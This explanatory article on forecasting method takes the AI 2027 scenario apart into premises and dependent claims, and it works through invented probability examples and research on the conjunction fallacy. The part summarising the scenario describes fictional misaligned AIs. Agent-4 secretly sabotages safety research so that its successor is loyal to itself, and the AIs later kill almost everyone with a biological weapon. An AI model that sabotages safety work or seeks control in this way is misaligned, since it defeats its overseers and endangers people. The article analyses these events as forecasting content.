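# Separating the key premise of an AI forecast from the claims that depend on it

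## What a scenario forecast claims

A scenario forecast describes how the coming years might go as a sequence of events, with actors, causes and consequences. It goes beyond a single estimate, such as the chance that some technology exists by 2030. In forecasts about artificial intelligence, the sequence often starts from one development, typically the point at which AI systems take over much of the work of AI research. Later events involve jobs, governments, rivalry between states and sometimes the end of humanity.

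A scenario of ordinary length contains dozens of separate claims, nearly all narrated in the same confident tone. A reader who says "I don't believe it" may mean that the date is too early, or may accept the date but doubt that anything so dramatic would follow. They may think governments would behave differently, or they may only find one lurid detail silly. Each of these disagreements has different consequences for what the reader should expect. Agreement is also ambiguous, because a reader who finds the story convincing does not necessarily accept every event in it, and could not say offhand which events they would have to give up if the first one failed to happen.

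### The story in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a widely read example of an AI scenario forecast. The AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit, released it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a shorter scenario in 2021. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, who worked on chips and computing power; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than a hundred readers.

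AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads its competitors by three to nine months. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its systems help it make algorithmic progress 50% faster than its staff would alone. China responds by gathering its best researchers around one company, DeepCent. Late in 2026 AI starts to take some jobs, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone with a copy can run it). In March OpenBrain has what *AI 2027* calls a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

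The takeoff comes next and lasts from automated coding to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. Algorithmic progress runs at four times the human-only pace in March, ten times in June and about fifty times in September. An AI better than any human at every part of AI research arrives in August, one vastly better in November, and superintelligence in December.

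After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and by October it has set up an Oversight Committee that includes both officials and company executives. Meanwhile, the AIs become misaligned, meaning they acquire goals their developers did not intend. By September, the current model, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging safety research so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. The company's researchers find suggestive evidence but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*.

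At this point the committee must decide whether to slow down, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the race ending, the company continues, and the AIs spread through business and government. They build a robot economy, reach a sham settlement with China's equally misaligned AI, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and succeeds with only a few months to spare.

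In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland gave several reasons why the scenario has two endings. The team wanted to work out what success would look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They also tried for a while to write a good ending that would hold up even if two or three months were not enough to solve the safety problem, but they could not make one seem realistic. The slowdown ending therefore describes a lucky escape, and the AI Futures Project tells readers not to take it as a recommendation.

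### The research behind the story

Five supplements accompany the scenario, and AI Futures Project's *Research* page matches each to a claim in the story:

- The compute forecast supports the prediction of AIs trained with a thousand times the computing power of GPT-4, and of hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants at work by 2027.
- The timelines forecast concerns the superhuman coder. It extends measurements by METR, a research organisation, of the length of task that AI systems can complete.
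- The takeoff forecast defends a gap of about one year between that coder and general superintelligence.
- The AI goals forecast discusses what the AIs might end up wanting, in defence of the assumption that they will not share their developers' aims.
- The security forecast covers stolen models and leaked research secrets.

Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, remarked that many people had missed these documents, and that they turned a "cool story" into a contribution to a debate. That is fair, but Lifland's account to AXRP suggests that the story was only partly based on their results. The team carried the compute numbers more or less straight into the narrative. For the AIs' goals, they listed hypotheses and put the one they thought most likely into the plot. The timelines and takeoff models came later. They helped with the spacing of the milestones, but mostly they explained reasoning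 that the story already contained, because moving the plot by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting.

The year in the title comes from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024, when the writing began. A mistake in the timelines model would therefore weaken the published argument for 2027 without showing that the date is wrong. Readers also should not treat the model as a neutral method that arrived at 2027 independently.

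The AI 2027 team held that date less firmly than the scenario's title suggests. They thought 2027 was close to the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance of the event having happened, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that beats top human experts at almost all cognitive work) as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The organisation wrote the post because several newspapers had implied that the team was confident of 2027. It had already added a note to the scenario's foreword in November 2025 to prevent the same misreading.

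### Which parts the authors meant

Lifland summarized the aim as telling a story that was as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give other people something to argue with. On the main points, such as the timelines, misalignment and government involvement, the team tried to write down what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in the rest, knowing that much of it would not happen.

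The authors do not classify every event in the story, and their remarks are scattered. The table collects the remarks about the story's main elements.

| In the story | What the authors have said about it |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Close to the most likely year; medians later |
| Superintelligence nine months after that | Roughly a median guess at the pace; up to about five times slower or faster is plausible |
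| China steals the model's weights | Plausible, given poor security at AI companies |
| The government becomes heavily involved | A main point, written as most likely |
| The AIs are misaligned | A main point, written as most likely |
| The AIs' exact goals | Perhaps 10 or 20%, as Lifland recalled it |
| One company well ahead of the rest | A default from early 2024; Lifland now expects a closer race |
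| The particular safety techniques that researchers try | Examples of what could happen, held with no confidence |
| AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 | No strong view on the timing; Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50% |

The row on the AIs' goals is the clearest case of a claim that the authors published while expecting it to be false. In the story, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge, influence and survival. Lifland argued that any specific answer would have been improbable, since nobody knows how to predict what a future AI will want. Giving one forced the team to explain how such goals could form. Readers who reject this particular answer hardly disagree with the team, unless they think the AIs would be safe, which contradicts one of the points the team most wanted to make.

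Some details do matter to the forecast, though. The scenario has a single leading company partly because that made the story easier to tell. By the time of publication the team could see the race tightening, but changing that detail would have meant changing the whole plot. Lifland thought that if several companies were close together, the public would see capabilities sooner after the companies did, and power would be at least a bit less likely to end up in one place. Competition might also make everyone less careful.

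A more technical example is the story's premise that the AIs stop reasoning in written English and instead pass themselves streams of numbers that humans cannot read. The AI Futures Project concedes in a side note that this may not happen. It adds that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

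The team also could not simply write down the most likely event at every step. Suppose that each month carries a 3% chance of something extraordinary. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, so a story built month by month on that rule will contain no shocks, even though we should expect some over several years. Lifland, who used this example, suspected that the team had still included too few strange events. The team also knew that each one would be easy to criticize, because that exact event would almost certainly not occur.

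The authors' confidence falls as the story goes on. They describe the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI begins to speed up its own development and the trends become harder to extend. The team's tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 of the story because, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, that is the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The committee, the whistleblower and both endings come later.

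### A small forecast with invented numbers

The full scenario is too large to calculate with, but a forecast with only three claims has the same kind of structure and can be checked by hand. **Its numbers are round figures invented for practice** and don't represent anyone's view of AI.

- **K**: by the end of 2028, AI does all the coding in AI research.
- **S**: superintelligence exists by the end of 2030.
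- **G**: a government takes direct control of a leading AI company by the end of 2030.

K resembles the superhuman coder of the 2025 scenario but sets a lower bar. K requires an automated coder, meaning AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company. The superhuman coder has to match a workforce with thirty copies of every human coder, each working thirty times faster. G is narrower than the government involvement in the story. An Oversight Committee of officials and executives might or might not count as direct control, and a forecaster would have to decide that before assigning G a probability.

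A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects a claim to be true. The forecast sets the probability of K at 0.30, written Pr(K) = 0.30. This is like saying that K comes true in 300 out of 1,000 possible futures that seem equally likely to the forecaster. If K turns out to be false, that alone does not show the forecaster was wrong, since the forecaster already considered that outcome more likely.

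Odds express the same judgement by comparing the chances for a claim with the chances against it. K holds in 300 futures and fails in 700, so its odds are 3 to 7. In general, a claim with probability p has odds of p to 1 − p, and odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b). People easily confuse "3 to 7", a probability of 3/10, with "3 in 7", a probability of 3/7. An even chance is a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1.

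A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. Pr(S given K) = 0.50 means that if we set aside every future in which K fails and look only at the 300 in which it holds, S is true in half of them. As a formula:

Pr(S given K) = Pr(S and K) / Pr(K)

The forecast contains five such numbers.

| Claim | On the supposition that | Probability |
|---|---|---|
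| S | K is true | 0.50 |
| S | K is false | 0.05 |
| G | K and S are both true | 0.40 |
| G | K is true and S is false | 0.10 |
| G | K is false | 0.05 |

Someone who estimates the probability of S given K is not claiming that K will happen. They can think K is very unlikely and still agree that S would have an even chance if K came true. Similarly, two people who disagree about when coding will be automated may agree about what would follow from it.

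Pr(S given K) can be high even if K does not cause S. Automated coding might raise the chance of superintelligence by speeding up research, but it might also be a sign that superintelligence is easier to reach than it could have been. Lifland told AXRP, about real forecasts, that if full coding automation arrives soon, then it took less computing power and algorithmic progress than it might have, and the remaining distance to superintelligence is probably shorter too. Pr(S given K) includes both effects without separating them.

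Finally, K is false if AI stalls, but also if AI takes over all the coding in March 2029, three months too late to count. Near misses like this are one reason to give S some chance even when K is false. The 0.05 in the table is an average over these near misses and futures in which nothing much happens.

With these numbers we can work out the probability of S itself, when nobody yet knows whether K will come true. There are two ways to arrive at superintelligence by the end of 2030, one with K and one without, and we add them, each weighted by how likely it is:

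Pr(S) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185

Of the 1,000 futures, S holds in 150 of the 300 where K is true and in 35 of the 700 where K is false, for a total of 185. The forecast therefore gives superintelligence by 2030 a probability of 18.5%. Someone who read only the part of the story after automated coding and took the probability to be 50% would overstate it by a factor of more than two and a half, because 0.50 is the probability of S if K is true.

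## Finding the premise that the other claims depend on

In the small forecast, K is easy to identify as the starting point because every conditional probability assumes either that K is true or that K is false. A real scenario has no such table. It presents a few dozen claims in chronological order, and readers have to work out which ones the others depend on.

A key premise is a claim that, if false, would greatly change the probability of many other claims in the same forecast. A claim whose probability depends on the premise is a downstream claim. "Greatly" and "many" are matters of degree, so a forecast can have several key premises, some more important than others. A claim can also be downstream of a key premise and have further claims that depend on it.

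### Where the idea comes from

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called Assumption-Based Planning to help the US Army plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) called an assumption important if its negation would significantly change an organisation's operations or plans. They admitted that this is an odd use of the word. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and had spent a great deal of money preparing for this. But its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not important in this sense. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, which was important because the whole plan depended on them.

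In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar replaced the term "important" with "load-bearing" and distinguished it from "vulnerable". An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. Nasty surprises come from assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. His example is a plan for dinner for two. The plan always depends on the other person turning up, so that assumption is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable on a first date, but probably pretty safe on a spouse's birthday.

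Finding these assumptions takes some work. Dewar and colleagues listed 23 for the Army, eight of which the planners had left unstated. Of the examples they published, Dewar and colleagues thought only the unstated ones were arguably important. Premises are also hard to find in scenarios, because a story describes events and a premise need not be an event.

Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise, the key assumptions check. They write down the assumptions behind a judgement, then ask how sure they are of each one and how the judgement would change if that assumption were wrong. This is closer to what the reader of a forecast has to do, because it starts from a judgement about the world instead of a plan.

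### The negation test

We can adapt the method to a forecast by listing the claims, supposing that each one in turn is false, and recording how the likelihood of the others changes. For a real scenario, we may only be able to record "much less likely" or "about the same", but for the small forecast we can calculate the change.

We first need the probability of G, that a government takes direct control of a leading AI company. If K is true, S has an even chance, so

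Pr(G given K) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

and overall

Pr(G) = 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.11

The table shows the result of each supposition. It takes the 0.05 for G when K is false to apply with or without S.

| Suppose that | K | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing is settled | 0.30 | 0.185 | 0.11 |
| K is false | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| S is false | 0.18 | – | 0.06 |
| G is false | 0.25 | 0.14 | – |

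Without K, the probability of superintelligence falls by almost three quarters and that of the government takeover by more than half. No other row shows drops as large, so of the three premises, K is the one the other claims depend on most.

The size of these falls partly reflects how likely K was to begin with. If a forecaster never expected K, then learning that it is false changes little. To measure the dependence itself, compare the two suppositions directly:

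Pr(S given K) − Pr(S given not K) = 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45

For G the difference is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The falls in the table follow from these differences. If K turns out false, the probability of S falls by Pr(K) times the difference, which is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. If K turns out true, it rises by Pr(not K) times the difference, which is 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315. For a forecaster who gave K a probability of 0.9 but agreed with everything else, including the difference of 0.45, the probability of S would fall by about 40 percentage points if K turned out false.

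One weakness of the difference is that it can also be large when measured from a conclusion to its premise. S is true in 185 futures and K is true in 150 of those, so Pr(K given S) is 0.81, while Pr(K given not S) is 0.18. The difference is 0.63, compared with 0.45 in the other direction. But nobody expects automated coding by 2028 *because* superintelligence will exist in 2030. S would be strong evidence that K had happened, but it isn't a reason for predicting K. The measure therefore helps only once we know which claims the forecaster uses as premises.

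### Claims that look like premises

Very little in *AI 2027* depends on the biological weapon, though it is probably what most people remember. Lifland told AXRP that the team thought the outcome was overdetermined once humans had handed everything over to misaligned AIs, and that the weapon was just the mechanism they specified. We could replace it with another mechanism without changing the rest of the story. We could also replace the AIs' exact goals, which the team thought improbable even as they wrote them down. An improbable claim is easy to attack, but refuting it may not affect the others. In the small forecast, G is the least likely claim, and supposing it false changes the other claims least.

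A claim can come early in a forecast's story without being a premise that the later claims depend on. In *AI 2027*, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil before the superhuman coder arrives. If employers kept hiring juniors as before, that would be some evidence against rapid progress in coding, but OpenBrain could still automate its own research.

People who argue about AI also talk a lot about cruxes. A person's crux is a claim that, if they changed their mind about it, would change their mind about the conclusion too. Unlike a premise, which is part of a forecast, a crux depends on the person. Suppose that Anna accepts all the conditional probabilities in the small forecast but gives K only a 5% chance. Ben accepts the 30% for K but thinks that automated coding would achieve little, and puts Pr(S given K) at 0.10. Anna's probability for S is 7.25% and Ben's is 6.5%, so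 they seem to agree. But if we convinced them both that K was certain, Anna would go to 50% and Ben only to 10%. K is Anna's crux. Ben's crux is his claim that automated coding would achieve little, so more evidence about when coding will be automated would do little to change his forecast.

### Shared causes, and the difference between supposing and doing

Two claims can also be correlated because they share a cause. An AI company with more computing power can serve more customers and train better models, so high revenue goes with high capability. A forecaster who learned that revenue had collapsed would therefore lower their estimate of capability. But if revenue fell because of a price war and the company kept all its chips, it could probably still train a next model about as good as previously expected, at least until the money ran short. Revenue and capability both depend on computing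 power, and neither is the other's premise.

Besides whatever effect K has on S, the two have a common cause, because both are more likely if AI progress turns out to be easy. Another set of invented numbers shows how to separate the two effects. Suppose superintelligence needs only modest advances in 300 of the 1,000 futures and large ones in the other 700.

| | K is true | K is false |
|---|---|---|
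| Modest advances needed | 200 futures, S in 130 | 100 futures, S in 20 |
| Large advances needed | 100 futures, S in 20 | 600 futures, S in 15 |

The totals are the same as before. In the top row, S is true in 65% of futures with K and 20% of those without it, so K makes a difference of its own. If K were only a sign, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

If a crash programme brought about K in all 1,000 futures without changing how hard the remaining research is, S would be true in 65% of the first 300 futures and 20% of the other 700, or 33.5% overall. This is well below the 50% we get by supposing that K is true, because most of the futures where K happens unaided are ones where superintelligence is fairly easy, whereas the crash programme also brings about K in all the hard ones. Similarly, a ban that prevented K everywhere would leave S at 7.75%, rather than the 5% we get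 by supposing that K is false.

A forecaster who hears that coding has been automated should use the 50%. A government deciding whether to fund or forbid the automation needs the other pair of numbers, because its choice changes the probability of S by about 26 points, not 45. The negation test gives the forecaster's answer, so it doesn't show that stopping the premise would stop everything that depends on it.

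### The premises of AI 2027

Three claims in *AI 2027* are good candidates for the premise that the others depend on: that AI automates coding around early 2027, that automated research feeds back strongly into further progress, and that the AIs are misaligned.

Most of the other dates depend on the date of automated coding. The theft does too, because Lifland told AXRP that in the scenario China decides to steal the model once OpenBrain's AIs come close to fully automating coding. The US government gets more involved for a related reason, as officials realise how much the technology matters and the company doesn't want to be caught hiding it. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2035 instead, these events could still happen in the same order. But Lifland expects the growth in investment, chips and research staff to slow within a few years if AI has not automated a good deal of work by then,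 so a missed date makes further delay more likely. It would also suggest a slower takeoff afterwards, because the delay and the slower takeoff would share a cause.

The feedback would be easy to leave off the list because it is never an event in the story. To estimate the length of the takeoff, the team asked how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. Lifland roughly recalled an estimate that humans would need about three years to get from the superhuman coder to an AI that also matched the best researchers, and that the coder would make research five times faster. At that speed, the step would take about seven months. If the coder made research only 1.5 times faster, it would take two years.

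In the team's newer model, the answer depends on two numbers, M and β, and research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. When AI software becomes ten times more efficient, the AIs get better at choosing experiments, which multiplies the research effort by 10^M. Making the software ten times more efficient again requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by a factor of 10^β. If M is greater than β, each round of improvement increases research by more than the next round requires, so progress keeps accelerating. If M is smaller, better software alone won't keep progress accelerating. Nobody has measured either number well. The estimate of M draws on surveys of how much better a company's best researcher is than its median one, and the estimate of β draws on the history of AI progress.

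Much of the story depends on the answer. *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the scenario, notes that by the end AI research runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI, making a decade of progress every day or so. The effects on jobs and industry also depend on it. As Alexander explained in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the takeoff happens inside a data centre, where factories and regulators can't delay it, and the scenario then considers how fast fully superintelligent AIs could automate a world that has hardly changed. With weak feedback, AI would enter the economy one modest improvement at a time. Even if OpenBrain had its coder in March 2027 as described, the Oversight Committee would have years to make a decision that takes it a few weeks in the story.

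The sabotage, the leaked memo, the committee's dilemma and the deaths all depend on the premise that the AIs are misaligned. The earlier events hardly depend on it, because China would still want to steal AIs that faithfully did what their developers wanted, and those AIs would still speed up research. This premise also has the least modelling behind it. When asked on the AXRP podcast how the team had settled on misalignment, Lifland said that it was probably just the team's median view going in, and that such views are hard to change. He said he was generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well.

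The table gives a rough judgement of how far some of the story's claims depend on each premise.

| Claim | Coding automated around 2027 | Strong feedback | Misaligned AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals the model in early 2027 | Strongly | Partly | Hardly |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Strongly | Strongly | Hardly |
| Robots transform the economy from 2028 | Strongly | Strongly | Hardly |
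| AIs sabotage safety research | Hardly | Partly | Strongly |
| AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 | For the date | For the date | Strongly |

*AI 2027* has no single key premise, because no column is marked "strongly" in every row. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy should still take the first three rows seriously. Someone who thinks automated coding is ten years away has an argument against the 2030 date in the last row but hardly any against the rest of it.

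### A premise that rests on one parameter

A forecast can depend mostly on a claim that has little support. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind the 2027 date. The simpler version of that model extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate.

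The horizon had been doubling every few months. If it continues to double at a steady pace, growth is exponential and the horizon can take many years to reach the level of a superhuman coder. The AI 2027 team gave that case 45%. They gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the remaining 10% to growth slower than exponential. We can add up the doublings in the superexponential case. Let t be the length of the first doubling and d the ratio of each doubling to the one before it, so that d = 0.9 in the original model. Then the total time for infinitely many doublings is

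t + d × t + d² × t + … = t / (1 − d)

The team's median for the first doubling was 4.5 months, which gives 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The formula doesn't include the present horizon, so, as titotal observed, the curve would reach infinity at the same moment if the model started from AIs that can only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

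What does matter is d:

| Ratio of each doubling to the last (d) | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 45 |
| 0.92 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 90 |
| 1.00 (exponential) | never |

These times leave out any help from AI with the research, and the real model stopped earlier, at its estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need. But they show how sensitive the date is to d. Changing d from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the wait, and the original model fixed d at 0.9. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a blog post broadly sympathetic to the scenario, agreed with titotal that nearly all the parameters should have been more uncertain, and added that this makes both faster and slower outcomes more likely.

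Lifland told AXRP that 0.9 had simply seemed roughly reasonable. He later tried to check it against his own experience of coding by judging how much easier it gets to extend a horizon as tasks grow longer, without looking at what his answers implied. His comparison of hours with weeks implied a d of about 0.93, and his comparison of weeks with years implied about 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted the past data poorly. Lifland said this was weak evidence, but there was little other evidence to use.

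The AI Futures Project replied in full around December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. On the point about nanoseconds, the team answered that a much shorter horizon should also come with a longer first doubling, which would shift the whole curve to the right. That seems right, though the date remains just as sensitive to d. They defended superexponential growth on conceptual grounds. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential at some point if such an AI is possible. They now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

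The argument is good, but it concerns only where the curve ends up. It doesn't show that the doublings are already getting shorter, or by how much, and the 2027 date depends on that. The team agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was not strong evidence either way. More similar data may not settle the question, since Lifland told AXRP that METR's set of tasks was basically saturated.

titotal also found a bug in how the model calculated the contribution of AI to AI research. Fixing it alone moved the median date for the superhuman coder back by nine months. The team then made all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of their own. With Lifland's parameters, the median went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

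The team called this a substantial change but said 2027 remained a serious possibility, and they argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal objected that people should not base life decisions on models without strong conceptual or empirical support. Both positions are compatible with the corrected figures. A 30% chance of something this consequential is worth preparing for, but the 30% rests on the same kind of guess about d as the 55% did, and a reader who finds 0.95 as natural as 0.92 could reasonably choose a lower number. The critique does little to weaken the other two premises, because it does not address misalignment and applies to the feedback only before coding is automated.

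### How broadly to state a premise

The negation test can go wrong if someone words the premise badly. For example, if the claim that AI keeps improving until 2030 has a probability of 98%, and we assume for simplicity that S is impossible without it, the claim passes the test, since supposing it false takes S from 18.5% to zero. But supposing it true only raises S to 18.9%. No particular date or event follows from the claim, so a forecaster who defends a scenario by pointing out that AI is still improving has given it almost no support. Dewar had the same problem with trivial assumptions, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. A plan may well depend on them, but they are not vulnerable, so they aren't worth the planner's time. It therefore helps to check how much more probable the other claims become if the premise is true, as well as how much less probable they become if it is false.

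A premise can also be too narrow. Suppose we replace K with the claim that AI first does all the coding in AI research in the last three months of 2028. This happens in 30 of the 1,000 futures, and S is true in 15 of them. S is also true in 170 of the other 970 futures, so supposing the claim false only lowers S from 18.5% to 17.5%. By the definition, the claim is not a load-bearing premise, even though automated coding matters as much as before. Most of the futures where automated coding leads to S now count as futures where the claim is false, because the automation comes shortly before or after those three months.

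*AI 2027* gives a month for everything, which makes it easy to mistake an exact date for the premise. If the superhuman coder arrived in June 2027 instead of March, the claim as written would be false, but the theft, the takeoff and the committee's decision could all still happen three months later. To find the premise, we have to widen the date into a range large enough that the story would have to change if the coder arrived outside it.

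## How likely the whole scenario is

Widening a claim's date range makes the claim more probable, but adding another claim makes the whole forecast less probable. This is because a conjunction, the statement that several claims are all true, can never be more probable than any one of them.

The chain rule gives the probability of a conjunction. We take the probability of one claim, multiply it by the probability of another on the supposition that the first is true, and continue in the same way, each time supposing everything that came before. For the small forecast:

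Pr(K and S and G) = Pr(K) × Pr(S given K) × Pr(G given K and S) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

Out of 1,000 futures, K is true in 300, K and S are both true in 150, and all three claims are true in 60. The order of the claims makes no difference. If we start with G, it is true in 110 futures, G and K are both true in 75, and all three are true in the same 60. But we can't multiply the overall probabilities of the three claims, because that would give 0.3 × 0.185 × 0.11, or about 0.006, a tenth of the correct 0.06.

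The whole story therefore has a probability of 6%, while G alone has 11%. Nearly half of the futures with a government takeover don't follow the whole story. In 15 of these, the government takes over a company after automated coding but without superintelligence, and in 35 it does so although K is false.

The 6% is the chance that the forecast comes true as written. An AI company's lawyers need the 11%, because they have to prepare for a government takeover whatever leads to it, and the 6% includes only takeovers that happen the way the story describes.

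A real scenario has many more claims, so its probability is tiny. Suppose the small forecast also named the agency that takes control, the month, the senator who objects and seven other details, and that each had a 70% chance given everything before it. That is generous for such details, but ten of them multiply to 0.028, so the probability of the whole story falls from 6% to about 0.17%, while the probability of K stays at 30%. A critic who quotes the 0.17% has shown only that the exact story almost certainly won't happen, which any sensible forecaster already believes.

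Any other future described in as much detail would also have a tiny probability, including one where AI stalls and a named company goes bankrupt in a named month. As Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Lifland, a bunch of unlikely concrete things will happen however the world turns out. We therefore have to compare two views of the future at the same level of detail.

The probability that every detail of a scenario comes true matters to someone who is relying on all of them. For example, a government that adopted the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* as its plan would need every lucky event in that ending to happen, so the joint probability would be the right number to use.

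### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

People often judge conjunctions as if extra detail made them more probable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) by questioning 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended in the same year. Both groups chose from nine options, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

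The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by large factors. The second figure was more than three times the first, but it should have been no higher, because every future with both events includes a suspension.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other events. Respondents gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In another question, 245 students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, but 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

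Their explanation is that when a story contains a cause and an effect, people find it natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause happened. That conditional probability is usually much higher than the probability that both happen, so it raises their estimate. In the small forecast, someone asked for the probability of K and S together should say 0.15, but the 0.50 for S given K comes to mind more easily. Each step of a good scenario makes the next one seem natural, so the reader keeps judging conditional probabilities and may never multiply them.

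The forecasters' estimates were probably inconsistent by more than a factor of three. If they believed that only half of all possible suspensions would come with an invasion of Poland, then an estimate of 0.47% for both events implies a 0.94% chance of a suspension, almost seven times the other group's estimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, pointed out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that because each group saw only one statement, the first group could not have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". But nobody gave both estimates, so no individual forecaster broke the rule, and we can't tell which group was wrong. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of Poland, in which case the mention of an invasion gave the second group useful information and 0.14% was too low.

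This second possibility is an argument for writing scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. A reader who carefully concludes that the whole story in the small forecast has a 6% chance must give a government takeover at least 6%, and may realise that their earlier estimate was too low. But Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, because a political analyst can always make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes, and each addition can only make it less probable.

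The AI 2027 team wanted some of this effect. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read all the way through. That helps people take a possibility seriously, but it also makes how convinced they feel at the end a poor guide to how likely the scenario is.

### How well the finding holds up

Most of the later debate concerned another problem in the same paper. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Doctors did no better with medical questions of this type. On average, 91% of their rankings rated the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unlikely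 symptom alone.

The psychologists Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that many of these answers were not mistakes. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely mathematical. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imagined non-native speaker. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical explanation.

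Hertwig also suspected that some people read "and" as "or". If we invite friends and colleagues to a party, we invite everyone who is a friend or a colleague. Someone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" this way should give a higher number for it than for "bank tellers".

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter jointly, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman asked students how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. Different groups judged different descriptions, including Hertwig's clearer wording, "bank tellers and are feminists". Some groups also judged unrelated categories, such as schoolteachers. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test online with 1,032 people.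 The table shows the average answers.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, one unrelated category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no unrelated category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five unrelated categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no unrelated category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

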